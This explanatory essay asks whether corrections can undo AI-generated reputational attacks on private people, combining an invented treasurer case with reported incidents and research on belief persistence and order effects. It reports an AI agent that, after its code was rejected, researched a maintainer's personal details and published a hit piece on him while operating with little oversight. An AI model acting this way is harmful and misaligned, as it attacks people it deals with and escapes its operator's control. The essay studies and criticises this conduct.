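# Can corrections undo AI-generated reputational attacks on private individuals?

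## The question and what counts as undoing the damage

A reputational attack is published material meant to make other people think worse of a named person. It may contain false claims, distorted facts, or guesses about the person's motives. Writing one used to take someone an evening or a week, which protected most people because few have enemies willing to spend that long. AI agents have removed most of that effort. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching the web and publishing pages, with little human supervision. In February 2026, an AI agent posted an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code, according to his account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

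The usual remedy is a correction, meaning any message telling people that a claim is false. A retraction is a correction from the source of the claim. A private individual is someone with no public role, little published about them and no ready audience for a reply. How much of the damage a correction can undo for such a person depends a good deal on what "undo" means, and an invented case helps distinguish the meanings.

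Joan Petrie is a payroll clerk and the unpaid treasurer of a rowing club. A former member asks an AI agent to get his membership fee back, and Petrie refuses because the deadline for refunds has passed. Overnight, the agent looks her up and publishes a page claiming that she took £4,000 out of the club's account in March, that she left her last job, at a housing charity, three weeks before an audit, and that she refused the refund because she is insecure and clings to the one scrap of authority she has. This is a grievance narrative, a story that casts its author as wronged and the target as the wrongdoer, often using real details about the target. Two days later, Petrie explains on the club's website that the £4,000 paid for a boat, and she posts the bank statement and the boatbuilder's invoice.

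### Four things a correction might restore

A club member who reads both the page and the reply will very likely stop believing that Petrie stole the money, because the invoice disproves the claim. Of the four outcomes, belief in the claim is the easiest to measure and probably the easiest to repair.

The invoice may do less to change his general impression of her. While he still believed the story, he may have concluded that she was dishonest, careless, or the sort of person around whom money goes missing, and the invoice doesn't directly address any of those conclusions. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, tested this with a news article about a fictional fraud. In two experiments, with 263 American and 429 Dutch adults, a correction reversed belief in the fraud more easily than it reversed readers' inferences about the person's traits. They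 explain this by arguing that an inference, once made, no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. In the dissertation *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), van Huijstee concludes that research looking only at belief has probably overestimated how well corrections work. The summary in VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026) more bluntly describes a "lasting stain".

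An earlier political science paper, Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016), reported a similar effect in three experiments. Negative political information kept shaping attitudes after readers had accepted that it was wrong, even when the correction came immediately. It is unclear how far this applies to Petrie. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Thorson's work on candidates accused of taking a felon's money, the effect appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed, and a club treasurer has no opposing party. Impressions can also recover completely. In both experiments in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, an accused scientist regained full credibility after exoneration.

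The damage can also show up in decisions, such as whether someone hires Petrie, rents her a flat, or asks her to dinner. A decision can go against her even when people's beliefs about her and their impression of her are more or less unharmed. An employer with two similar candidates may think the accusation is nonsense and still pick the candidate without one, because that choice has no downside for the employer. *Examining the effect of prison time on landlords willingness to rent* found that landlords were less likely to answer people whose convictions had been overturned than people in a comparison group, even when the applicant explained that DNA evidence had cleared him. Prison carries far more stigma than a web page, so the study shows only that a decisive correction can fail to change a decision, not how often that would happen to someone like Petrie. *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophical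 treatment of false AI statements about people, describes a "soft" blacklist on which employers quietly pass over the subject of a debunked story. People on such a list do not know they are on it, so they do not know whom to reply to.

The last outcome is the stored record, which is whatever a search engine or an AI assistant returns when somebody types in the person's name. Petrie's reply may convince every member of the club but leave the agent's page unchanged, and an employer who looks her up three years later could still find it. Shambaugh also worried that a recruiter's chatbot might find the post about him and report it as fact. Formal records raise the same problem. Uggen, Vuolo and colleagues (2014), in *The Edge of Stigma*, noted that background checks had begun to turn up arrests for minor crimes that never led to charges.

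The record can also be false when hardly anyone believes it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a survey of responses to AI incidents, lists the case of a Norwegian man who, ChatGPT stated, had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. His neighbours presumably needed no correction, but he needed the system to stop producing the statement for strangers. The digital rights group noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority. The survey lists no decision or fine, but it reports that ChatGPT now searches current news articles when looking for information.

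The opposite also happens. If the company hosting the page about Petrie deletes it, the record is clean, but the forty people who read it on the first morning still remember it.

### What sets a private individual apart

American defamation law distinguishes private individuals from officials and public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court called self-help the first remedy for any victim of defamation, meaning that the victim contradicts the lie to limit the harm. Private individuals are "more vulnerable to injury" because they have less access to the channels they would need to do this. The Court added in a footnote that rebuttal "seldom suffices" for anyone, and that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

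The legal category of private individuals is wider than one might expect. In law, a public figure is someone with general fame or someone who has stepped into a particular controversy. Elmer Gertz was a lawyer who had published several books and sat on civic committees, but the Court held that he was not a public figure, partly because none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. Petrie is far more obscure than Gertz, and her obscurity affects more than her access to an audience.

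Most people who find the page will know nothing else about Petrie, whereas voters can weigh an accusation of theft against a senator's long public history. The charge may also affect readers' opinion of her even if they have no reason to trust the site. In *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020) showed participants headlines about the behaviour of unfamiliar people on the websites of well-known German media. Negative headlines lowered participants' judgements of the person whether they trusted or distrusted the source. The experiment did not include anonymous blogs, which might influence readers less than a distrusted newspaper does.

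Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a withdrawn claim may persist more when it fits something people already think, such as a prejudice about mental illness or a dislike of the other party. Petrie's obscurity may therefore help her, since strangers have no prior view of her for the accusation to fit. But they do have views about treasurers and missing money, and an agent that has researched its target can pick the accusation that sounds most plausible.

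She also depends on the opinions of far fewer people than a politician does, and each one matters more. A politician can lose two per cent of the vote to a false story and keep the seat. Petrie's position depends on the club committee, her present employer, perhaps a landlord, and whoever reads her next job application. Part of her task is easier than a politician's, because she can telephone the committee this evening and go through the bank statement line by line, but she cannot do this with employers she has not yet applied to.

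### What can be refuted

The three accusations on the page differ in kind, and the invoice answers only one of them.

"She took £4,000" is a false factual claim. The event either happened or did not, and someone with no opinion of Petrie can check the relevant documents. A correction can show that the claim is false by citing those documents.

The remark about the audit is true but misleading. Petrie did leave three weeks before it, but the agent left out that the charity holds an audit every year and that she had handed in her notice four months earlier. To respond, she has to confirm the damaging fact before she can explain the context. Sometimes misleading framing does contain a claim that can be refuted. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) that a writer who draws a conclusion from incorrect or incomplete facts may still be implying a false assertion,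 even if the writer adds "in my opinion". Petrie's dated notice would contradict a claim that she fled the audit, but if the agent only put the two dates side by side and let readers connect them, she has no false statement to deny.

The third accusation, that she refused the refund out of insecurity, imputes a motive, and no document bears on it. In *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf, Incorporated*, the federal appeals judge Posner (1993) dealt with a similar complaint from Luther Haynes, who objected that a work of history implied he had left one woman for another because of money. Posner answered that such motives "can never be known for sure (even by Luther)" and that anyone may speculate about them from known behaviour. Petrie can say that she was applying the refund rule and show that she applied it to everyone, which makes the accusation less likely. But she cannot prove that she felt secure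 while doing it, and a long public denial would probably not help.

Judges in these cases were deciding who may sue, not what readers go on believing. But the legal test is whether any evidence could show the statement to be false, and a correction that aims to refute a statement has to meet the same condition. Posner also dismissed Haynes's remaining complaints because the disputed details, even if wrong, would not have changed the impression left by facts that Haynes accepted. Similarly, if Petrie had taken £3,000, correcting the figure of £4,000 would not have helped her. She is in a better position because the theft is the page's main accusation and it is false. Yet a reader who accepts her proof may still see her as a woman who quit before an audit and is said to be insecure.

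### Terms for what happens after the reply

Psychologists call it the continued influence effect when a claim keeps affecting people's judgement after they have been told it is false. In the standard demonstration, people read in a report of a warehouse fire that somebody stored flammable materials carelessly. They are then told that this detail was wrong, but many still mention the materials when asked why the fire spread so fast. A member of Petrie's club would show the same effect if they read the invoice and accepted it but still preferred someone else to count the raffle money.

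First-exposure advantage is the extra weight people give to the account they encounter first. The agent had a two-day head start on Petrie. Whether this kind of head start helps seems to depend on details as small as when people make their judgment. Mickelberg and colleagues cite work in which participants gave more weight to early information when they gave one rating at the end, but more to late information when they gave a rating after every item.

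The refutation cost asymmetry is the gap between the small effort of making a false claim and the larger effort of disproving it. The agent made its claim in minutes, but Petrie needed a weekend and the help of a bank and a boatbuilder to disprove it. How much of the damage her correction undoes depends on coverage, the share of people who saw the attack and also see the correction, and on residual influence, the share of the original damage that remains in people who have seen the correction.

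She could in principle have acted earlier. Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people about a false claim or manipulation technique and showing them how to answer it before they encounter it. If the agent's emails had turned threatening in the spring, the club might have told its members what kind of page to expect and what the accounts really contained.

### How an experiment measures what is left

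Nobody can observe what Petrie's reputation would have been without the page. Experimenters get around this problem by using a control group, which goes through the same procedure but never sees the false claim. In one of three experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues, 300 Americans read 27 statements about a man called John, nearly all of them dull. A third of the participants read that John had kicked his dog hard in the head. Another third read the same claim and then a retraction. The control group read something harmless instead. Comparing the retraction group with the group that read only the claim shows whether the retraction helped, but a comparison with the control group is needed to show how much harm remained. A study without a control group can make a correction look successful when half the harm is still there.

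Researchers usually report such a difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. A d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, roughly 58 per cent of one group score above the average of the other, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. Without a retraction, the dog-kicking story lowered John's likability by an amount that converts to a d of about 1.8, which is very large. After the retraction, the gap from the control group was about 0.4. The retraction removed roughly four-fifths of the damage, but the rest was still detectable.

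In the other two experiments, where John was accused of having an affair with his best friend's wife or cutting down his neighbours' chestnut tree, the researchers detected no remaining effect of the accusation after the retraction. But with about a hundred people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect, and when they tested whether any remaining effect was negligible, they could not confirm that it was. The conditions also favoured John. Every participant who was due a retraction saw it, clearly labelled, six statements after the accusation and within a task that took about eight minutes. Petrie's reply came two days later, on a website that many readers of the agent's page will never visit.

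## Documented attacks and what followed the corrections

### The agent and the matplotlib volunteer

The attack on Shambaugh grew out of a dispute over a small speed improvement to matplotlib. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and its volunteers had been receiving more and more poor code from AI agents, so they required a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he had found and measured the improvement himself, and that he spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken him because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The code came instead from MJ Rathbun, the account of an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little oversight. Shambaugh closed the request.

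On 11 February 2026, the agent published a 1,100-word post about Shambaugh and linked to it in the matplotlib discussion. It had gone through his past contributions looking for hypocrisy and had searched the web for personal details. The post argued that he felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh said the agent had invented some details, but its main accusations were prejudice and insecurity, which no document can disprove. He could point to the rule and to the purpose of beginners' tasks. The maintainers decided only after the rejection that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone, so that decision is not evidence of his motives at the time.

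Shambaugh began drafting a reply the same day and published it on 12 February. He said in the title that an AI agent had written a hit piece about him, which probably helped him more than any argument about his motives because it gave readers a reason to distrust the attack's author. A target who could not show that a machine had written the attack would not have this defense.

A few days later, he wrote on The Shamblog that the reply had "worked, for now". But he had also estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly in places where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. People who started from his own account, or from the full discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, generally took his side. The estimate is an impression rather than a count, and people who comment on such stories are not typical readers. It also can't distinguish the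 effect of reading the agent's post first from the effect of reading only that post. Some of the hostile commenters may never have seen his reply. If so, their comments are evidence that the correction didn't reach enough people, but say little about how well it worked on those who read it.

### A second false account, this time from a news site

On 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica reported the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. He guessed that a chatbot had made them up because it could not read his blog, which blocks AI systems. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said he had been ill and had mistakenly quoted ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog as Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh objected publicly, and Ars withdrew the article. 404 Media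 dates the withdrawal to the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts it two days later. On 15 February, the editor-in-chief published a note admitting the fabrication and apologising to Shambaugh. Ars later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism confirmed.

This retraction was about as good as anyone could hope for. It came quickly, from the source of the error, under an editor's name, and drew more than 1,300 comments. It still misled some readers, who took its brief notice that the story "did not meet our standards" to mean that the attack itself had not happened as reported. The invented quotations had been harmless in themselves, but the vague retraction cast doubt on Shambaugh's true account. He asked Ars to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

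### Who was behind MJ Rathbun

No editor or equivalent was responsible for the agent's post. The agent published an apology within days, but the attack stayed online. Six days after the attack, an anonymous person came forward as the agent's operator and described the project as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. In an account that Shambaugh reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator said they had sent the agent messages of five to ten words, had not asked for the attack and had not read it before publication. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to act more professionally, but did not explain why they then left it running.

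The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent may have written some of the lines itself, since OpenClaw agents can edit these files.

Observers disagree about how independently the agent acted. On the day of Shambaugh's reply, the developer Willison (2026) thought the agent was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with its own blog post. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media wrote that the public evidence could not rule out a human pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh later estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it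 or produced it by manually prompting an AI in a chat window.

His best evidence is a log of the account's activity on GitHub. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have, and it attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, and outsiders can't check most of their story. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours without leaving a trace in the log. So the log makes it unlikely that a human typed the post, but it is much weaker evidence that no human asked for it.

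The answer has limited bearing on Shambaugh's reputation, because either way he had no named person to press for a retraction. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went inactive, but he also asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. That choice made sense for someone whose own version was already widely known. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* presented him as an example to the society's members, though it added that he had lost a great deal of privacy by going public. Many people who now know what the agent called him learned it from coverage of his reply.

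### The Pikesville recording

Eric Eiswert had worked in Baltimore County schools for 27 years and was principal of Pikesville High School when a recording began to spread online on 17 January 2024. In it, a voice like his insulted Black students and the local Jewish community. Eiswert was known in his district, so he was less obscure than the private individuals most at risk from this kind of attack, but the recording soon reached a national audience that he did not have. One copy was approaching two million views within hours, about 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal racist audio stokes AI alarm* reported that an activist with nearly a million followers demanded Eiswert's dismissal and later admitted that he had been fooled.

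Eiswert immediately denied making the remarks. He told detectives that same day that he thought the clip was AI-generated and that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, was responsible. His union gave a local reporter the same explanation, but when she published it, many readers took it as an excuse and grew angrier. Former colleagues defended his character, while many current and former students believed the recording, according to The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper.

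The union says that within 48 hours it gave the school district a forensic analysis showing the clip was fake, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. Eiswert's lawyers say the superintendent would say publicly only that she could not confirm the recording was genuine. In March, experts consulted by The Banner found overwhelming signs of AI. On 25 April, 99 days after the clip spread, the police announced that they had conclusive evidence it was not authentic, and they arrested Darien. One forensic analyst had found traces of AI-generated speech with background noise added afterwards, and another had found that someone had spliced several recordings together.

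The police confirmed what Eiswert had said on the first day, but far more people believed them, partly because they had no obvious interest in protecting him and partly because an arrest gave the public a culprit and a motive. Eiswert had been investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorised to his own roommate. Detectives took nine months to get into Darien's phone, and then found that he had used a voice-cloning website and supplied it with a recording of a private conversation in Eiswert's office.

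In April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations. He did not admit guilt but acknowledged that prosecutors could prove the charge. The judge gave him four months in jail (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*). In November 2026, a federal court sentenced him for an unrelated crime, sexual exploitation of a child. The headline *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced* (Segelbaum, 2026) shows how new events in Darien's life can bring the recording back into the news.

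#### What happened to Eiswert and to "Kathy"

The district put Eiswert on paid leave in January, and he did not return to Pikesville that school year. He received threats, and his union said he needed police at his home. He then became principal of a middle school in the same county, a move his lawyers called a breach of his contract. He sued the district, Darien and others, and the case settled in late 2025 on terms The Banner could not obtain. At the sentencing, he said he was slowly rebuilding his career. The judge predicted that a good part of the community would always see him differently, whether he deserved it or not.

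The BBC's reporting gives some support to that prediction. Four months after the police announcement, a Pikesville resident called Sharon talked to the reporter for several minutes as though the recording were real. When her husband reminded her that it was fake, she agreed that she had found this out but said she was still angry. This looks very much like the continued influence effect outside a laboratory. Alfie Malone, a Baltimore resident who had shared the clip, said a friend of his still hadn't heard that it was fake. Better evidence wouldn't have helped that friend, because the correction hadn't reached him. These two conversations can't show how common either problem was.

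The recording also damaged Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal, who never speaks in it. The voice addresses a "Kathy", and listeners decided that this was Albert. She sued Darien and the district in June 2026. According to The Banner, she alleges in her complaint that parents and students called her a racist, that she received threats, and that she moved to a job supervising online learning to get out of the public eye. She also alleges that the top search results for her name still refer to the clip. If so, her name is still tied to the recording more than two years after the public learned it was fake. Albert is much closer than Eiswert to being a private individual with little else online for a search engine to show.

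### The gun shop owner and the invented face

On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Social media users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to remove the agent's mask from video stills, and it generated a face. The image analyst Hany Farid explained in OPB's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that such tools tend to make up facial details, so the result can look sharp without resembling anyone involved. The images soon circulated with the name Steve Grove.

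Steven Grove owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and says he has never been to Minnesota. He woke the next morning to accusations all over his Facebook pages. That same day, news outlets named the actual agent, and Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, rated the identification of Grove false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Although the correction was unusually fast, Meta had already removed Grove's personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal, leaving him without one of the few places where he could have answered. Hillis (2026) reports in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* that he also faced threats to himself and his family and damage to his business.

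The same rumour also spread about another Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The paper denied any link to the agent. Hillis recounts that attackers then accused it of covering up the truth, and kept doing so after other outlets had identified the agent. The paper's large audience did not protect the publisher, because his accusers could treat its denial as evidence of a cover-up. The gun shop owner was of no use for that accusation, and his obscurity may have helped him there.

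### Text messages shown to a court

Melissa Sims's case had almost no public audience. In November 2024, she called the police during a dispute with her boyfriend in Florida, and they arrested her for battery. A judge ordered her to have no contact with him. Police later arrested her again over text messages that she appeared to have sent him. Sims says he made them with AI, and she told WFTV that phone company records proved she had not sent them. No court has ruled on where the messages came from. Pradelli and Mettendorf (2026) reported the case for the broadcaster WPVI in *'No one verified the evidence'*, and the former boyfriend did not respond to WPVI.

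Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charge over the messages, a long time for a question that phone records could help settle. In December 2025 a jury acquitted her of the battery. By then she had spent one or two days in jail, depending on the report. But her evidence went to the same people who had acted on the messages, so she did not have to look for an unknown audience, and they had the power to reverse the decision.

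### Which outcomes recovered

| Target | Time to correction | Who issued it | Recovered most | Recovered least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | One day | Shambaugh himself | Belief and impression, among people who read his account | Stored record: the attack stayed online after the apology |
| Eiswert | Denial the same day; police finding after 99 days | Eiswert and his union, then police | Belief | Impression among some residents; his post at Pikesville |
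| Albert | 99 days, through the finding about the clip | Police | Unclear | Stored record, by her account |
| Grove (gun shop) | One day | News outlets and fact-checkers | Unclear | Meta's decision to remove his account |
| Sims | Eight months | Prosecutors, by dropping the charge | The decision to charge her | Time already spent in jail |

The results seem to depend less on a correction's speed than on whether it reaches someone with power over the target who acts on it. Grove's correction came almost at once but did not save his account, while Sims's came very late and still ended the case over the messages. If the union's account is right, Eiswert's employer had good evidence within two days that the recording was fake, but the public waited another three months to hear that from an official.

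Belief also seems to recover before other things do, as the experiments by van Huijstee and colleagues would suggest. Sharon accepted that the clip was fake but stayed angry. However, her reaction only illustrates the pattern, because nobody surveyed Pikesville before and after the announcement to measure it.

### What case reports cannot show

Reported cases like these probably overrepresent successful corrections, because they had to draw attention, and reporters usually need some evidence that an accusation is false before they describe it as a smear. If a treasurer loses her position over a fabricated page and never disproves it, she will appear in the news, if at all, as a treasurer who took money.

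News coverage also leaves out minor attacks, such as one that six people read and the target settles with one telephone call. The published cases may overstate both the harm of a typical attack and how often victims clear their names, and nobody knows how many attacks of either kind go unreported. The cases have no control group. Eiswert might eventually have moved to another school without any recording, and Shambaugh's critics might have disliked his decision even if the agent had never written about him.

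Shambaugh's case is an especially poor guide to what an ordinary target can expect. He called himself "uniquely well-prepared". He immediately recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might turn up at his house. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' lists, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply, which most targets would find harder to do. He had a blog to publish it on, readers who understood the software, and a time-stamped public discussion in which anyone could check what he had said to the agent. Reporters then spread his account well beyond those readers.

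The other targets had different kinds of help. Eiswert had a union, forensic experts and a police investigation, and Sims had a lawyer. Their attackers also differed from his. Darien used an AI tool himself, so detectives could trace an email account, search a phone and arrest him. The operator of MJ Rathbun has come forward only anonymously.

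## Whether the first account wins

The comments on the matplotlib dispute can't show whether the agent's supporters were swayed by reading its account first or had never read Shambaugh's. Readers who were swayed need a more persuasive reply, while those who never read his account only need to see it. Laboratory experiments can at least partly separate the two explanations, because every participant reads both accounts and only the order varies.

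### The same facts in two orders

In a classic experiment reported in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) gave 34 people six words describing someone: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able man with some faults, while most of the second described a man whose faults got in the way of his abilities. Psychologists call this a primacy effect, meaning that early information counts for more. The opposite, when later information counts for more, is a recency effect.

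Asch thought that the first words we hear about a person shape how we understand the later ones. "Critical" sounds like a strength in someone we already think intelligent, but like spite in someone we already think envious. If he was right, the agent's opening accusation does some of its damage by changing how readers interpret the true details that follow. A reader who has just read that Petrie took £4,000 will probably see her departure three weeks before an audit as an escape. A reader who has just looked at the boatbuilder's invoice may see nothing suspicious in the timing.

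The effect was far from universal. When Asch gave both orders to a further 24 people, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not, some of them because they had waited for the whole list before forming a view. In another variation, 52 people heard the first three words and the last three as descriptions of two different men, then learned that both described the same man. Of these, 32 had trouble forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 people who had heard all six words together. A club member who has thought of Petrie as a thief for two days may have similar trouble when her reply describes a careful treasurer. But 33 of the 52 said they had dealt with the conflict by forming an entirely new impression, which gives some reason to think a late reply can still work.

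People seem to form an early guess and read later evidence in its light, even when they have a reason to concentrate. Dennis and Ahn, in *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, tested whether primacy occurs because people get bored and stop paying attention. Their question was about causes instead of people. Yale undergraduates looked at 40 cases in which a patient had or had not eaten an exotic plant and had or had not developed a reaction. Over the whole series, the plant made no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, students rated its effect at 17 on average when most of the supporting cases came first and −3 when most of the contrary cases came first (d = 0.75, with only 17 participants). Boredom can't explain much of this effect, because d was still 0.57 when a second experiment offered a reward for accuracy, against 0.71 without a reward, and 0.52 when a third doubled the number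 of cases.

### Judging once or judging as you go

Asch's participants and the Yale students gave their judgement at the end. The advantage can switch sides when people give a rating after every item, as Stewart found in the work that Mickelberg and colleagues cite. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is an attempt to explain when each pattern appears. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, use a simplified form of its central formula:

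S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is a person's opinion after the k-th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_{k−1} is their opinion before it. The evidence is x_k, and s(x_k) is how strongly the person takes it to count for or against, from −1 to 1. R is the reference point they compare it with, which is zero if they only judge whether the evidence is favourable or unfavourable. The weight w_k determines how far the evidence moves their opinion.

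The weight produces the order effect. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model as one in which the higher someone's current opinion is, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it. The simplest way to write this is to set w_k equal to S_{k−1} for unfavourable evidence and to 1 − S_{k−1} for favourable evidence.

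Suppose a club member rates Petrie's honesty at 0.8 and finds the accusation (−0.5) and her reply (+0.5) equally strong. If he reads the accusation first, his rating falls by 0.8 × 0.5, to 0.4, and the reply then raises it by 0.6 × 0.5, to 0.7. If he reads the reply first, his rating rises by 0.2 × 0.5, to 0.9, and the accusation then lowers it by 0.9 × 0.5, to 0.45. His final rating is therefore 0.25 higher when he reads Petrie's reply last. When the evidence is weighted this way, the gap always equals the strength of the accusation multiplied by the strength of the reply, whatever his starting rating.

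In the model, someone who judges once instead combines all the evidence into a single value, which could be a weighted average, and adjusts their opinion in one step. If whatever comes first gets 70 per cent of the weight and the accusation comes first, the combined value is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2, and the opinion falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If the reply comes first, the combined value is +0.2, and the opinion rises from 0.8 to 0.84.

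| How the reader judges | Accusation, then reply | Reply, then accusation |
|---|---|---|
| After each item | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Once, at the end | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The inputs are invented, and the 70 per cent assumes a primacy effect, so only the directions of the results are meaningful. They suggest that the agent's two-day head start was a smaller advantage than it looks. A member who read the page on Monday, decided that Petrie was a thief and told his wife so has already made one judgement by the time he reads the reply on Wednesday. Because he is judging as he goes, Petrie's reply may benefit from coming last, provided that members see it.

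An employer who searches her name and skims the results is much closer to someone who judges once at the end. For that employer, the first account is the one nearest the top of the page, whatever the publication dates. If the agent's page ranks above the club's website, it may keep the advantage of coming first with every new employer for years. But Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to work through long or complicated evidence piece by piece even when nobody asks for an opinion until the end, which would favour whatever they read last. An employer who reads both pages properly may therefore behave more like the club member.

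#### How well the formula does

There is fairly good evidence that people who revise a judgement step by step give more weight to what they learn last. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment by Bergus and colleagues in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection. Their initial estimate was 0.67. Those who saw her history and physical examination first went up to 0.78, then down to 0.51 after the laboratory results. Those who saw the laboratory results first went down to 0.44, then up to 0.59 after the history and examination. Both groups saw the same evidence, but their final estimates differed by eight percentage points depending on which part came last.

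Knowing the subject doesn't seem to prevent this effect. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, had 40 students identify aircraft as friendly or hostile on a simulated radar screen, with feedback, for 50 rounds. The students learned most of the real odds, but when they later rated an aircraft on two conflicting clues, the last clue still swayed the final rating. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect even after training meant to help people understand the task. The effect also grew as the conflicting items differed more in value, roughly as the multiplication above predicts.

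Average effects may hide large differences between readers. In an experiment by Sarnoff, order substantially affected only a quarter to a third of participants, who overreacted to the newest signal when it contradicted what they already thought. If readers of Petrie's page are similar, most would reach about the same conclusion whichever account they read first.

Research on accusations gives only thin support to the idea that when people make a judgement matters. When Mickelberg and colleagues had participants rate a man repeatedly, a withdrawn accusation left no detectable trace in any of four experiments. When participants rated him only once, at the end, only the accusation of kicking a dog left a trace. That effect is in the direction the model predicts, but it was one result out of three and could easily be specific to that accusation.

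Applying any of this to corrections also calls for care, because every word on Asch's list remained true, as did the physicians' laboratory results. If a reader believes an invoice showing that the £4,000 bought a boat, they should discard the accusation rather than weigh the invoice against it, and the formula has no step for discarding evidence.

### Questions, denials and weak replies

The agent could have avoided asserting anything by asking on the page, "Where did the rowing club's £4,000 go?" Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981) studied headlines of this kind in *Incrimination Through Innuendo*. Participants rated political candidates after reading headlines about them. Some headlines asserted something incriminating, such as a link to the Mafia, while others asked whether it was true, denied it or reported something neutral. Questions did nearly as much harm as assertions, and even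 denials left candidates looking somewhat worse than neutral headlines did. Making the source less credible weakened assertions considerably but had much less effect on questions.

*Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) suggests that listeners treat a pointed question as evidence, even when the speaker has offered none, because the ordinary rules of conversation lead them to assume the speaker has a reason for asking. That assumption is unreliable for a page written by an AI agent, which can produce a pointed question about anybody without any grounds. Readers who know that a machine wrote the page might stop making the assumption, but those who take the author for a disgruntled club member will presumably keep making it.

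The result for denials is more troubling for Petrie, because it limits how much she can gain by replying first. A reply has to mention the accusation, so people who have never heard it will learn from "Treasurer did not steal £4,000" that somebody thinks she did. The right-hand column of the table, where the reply comes first, therefore makes her position look better than it is unless the reply contains proof as well as a denial. Wegner's participants saw only a headline, without proof such as an invoice.

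For some readers, a weak reply can be worse than silence. Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game in which participants judged whether five hidden sticks were, on average, longer than five inches. A contestant chose one stick to show them and would earn a reward if they answered "longer". Of 723 participants, about two-thirds had said beforehand that such a contestant would show the longest stick. When the contestant showed them one only slightly longer than five inches, their belief that the average was above five inches fell to about 35 out of 100, where 50 was neutral. They reasoned that he would have shown a longer stick if he had one. The remaining third stayed at 50.

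Petrie is in the contestant's position, since everyone knows which verdict she wants. If she answers the accusation with a friend's opinion that she is a lovely person, a suspicious reader may wonder why she hasn't posted the bank statement. Posting the invoice wouldn't raise that suspicion. The same reasoning could work against an attacker whose strongest accusation is obviously weak, although an AI agent can keep searching until it finds a stronger one.

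### Corrections a second late

Most of the experiments on order take a few minutes and collect judgements on the spot, so they leave open whether people remember a correction. In *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) retested people after a week. Across two experiments, 2,683 participants saw 18 true and 18 false news headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after rating its accuracy. A control group saw no tags. In the retest, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

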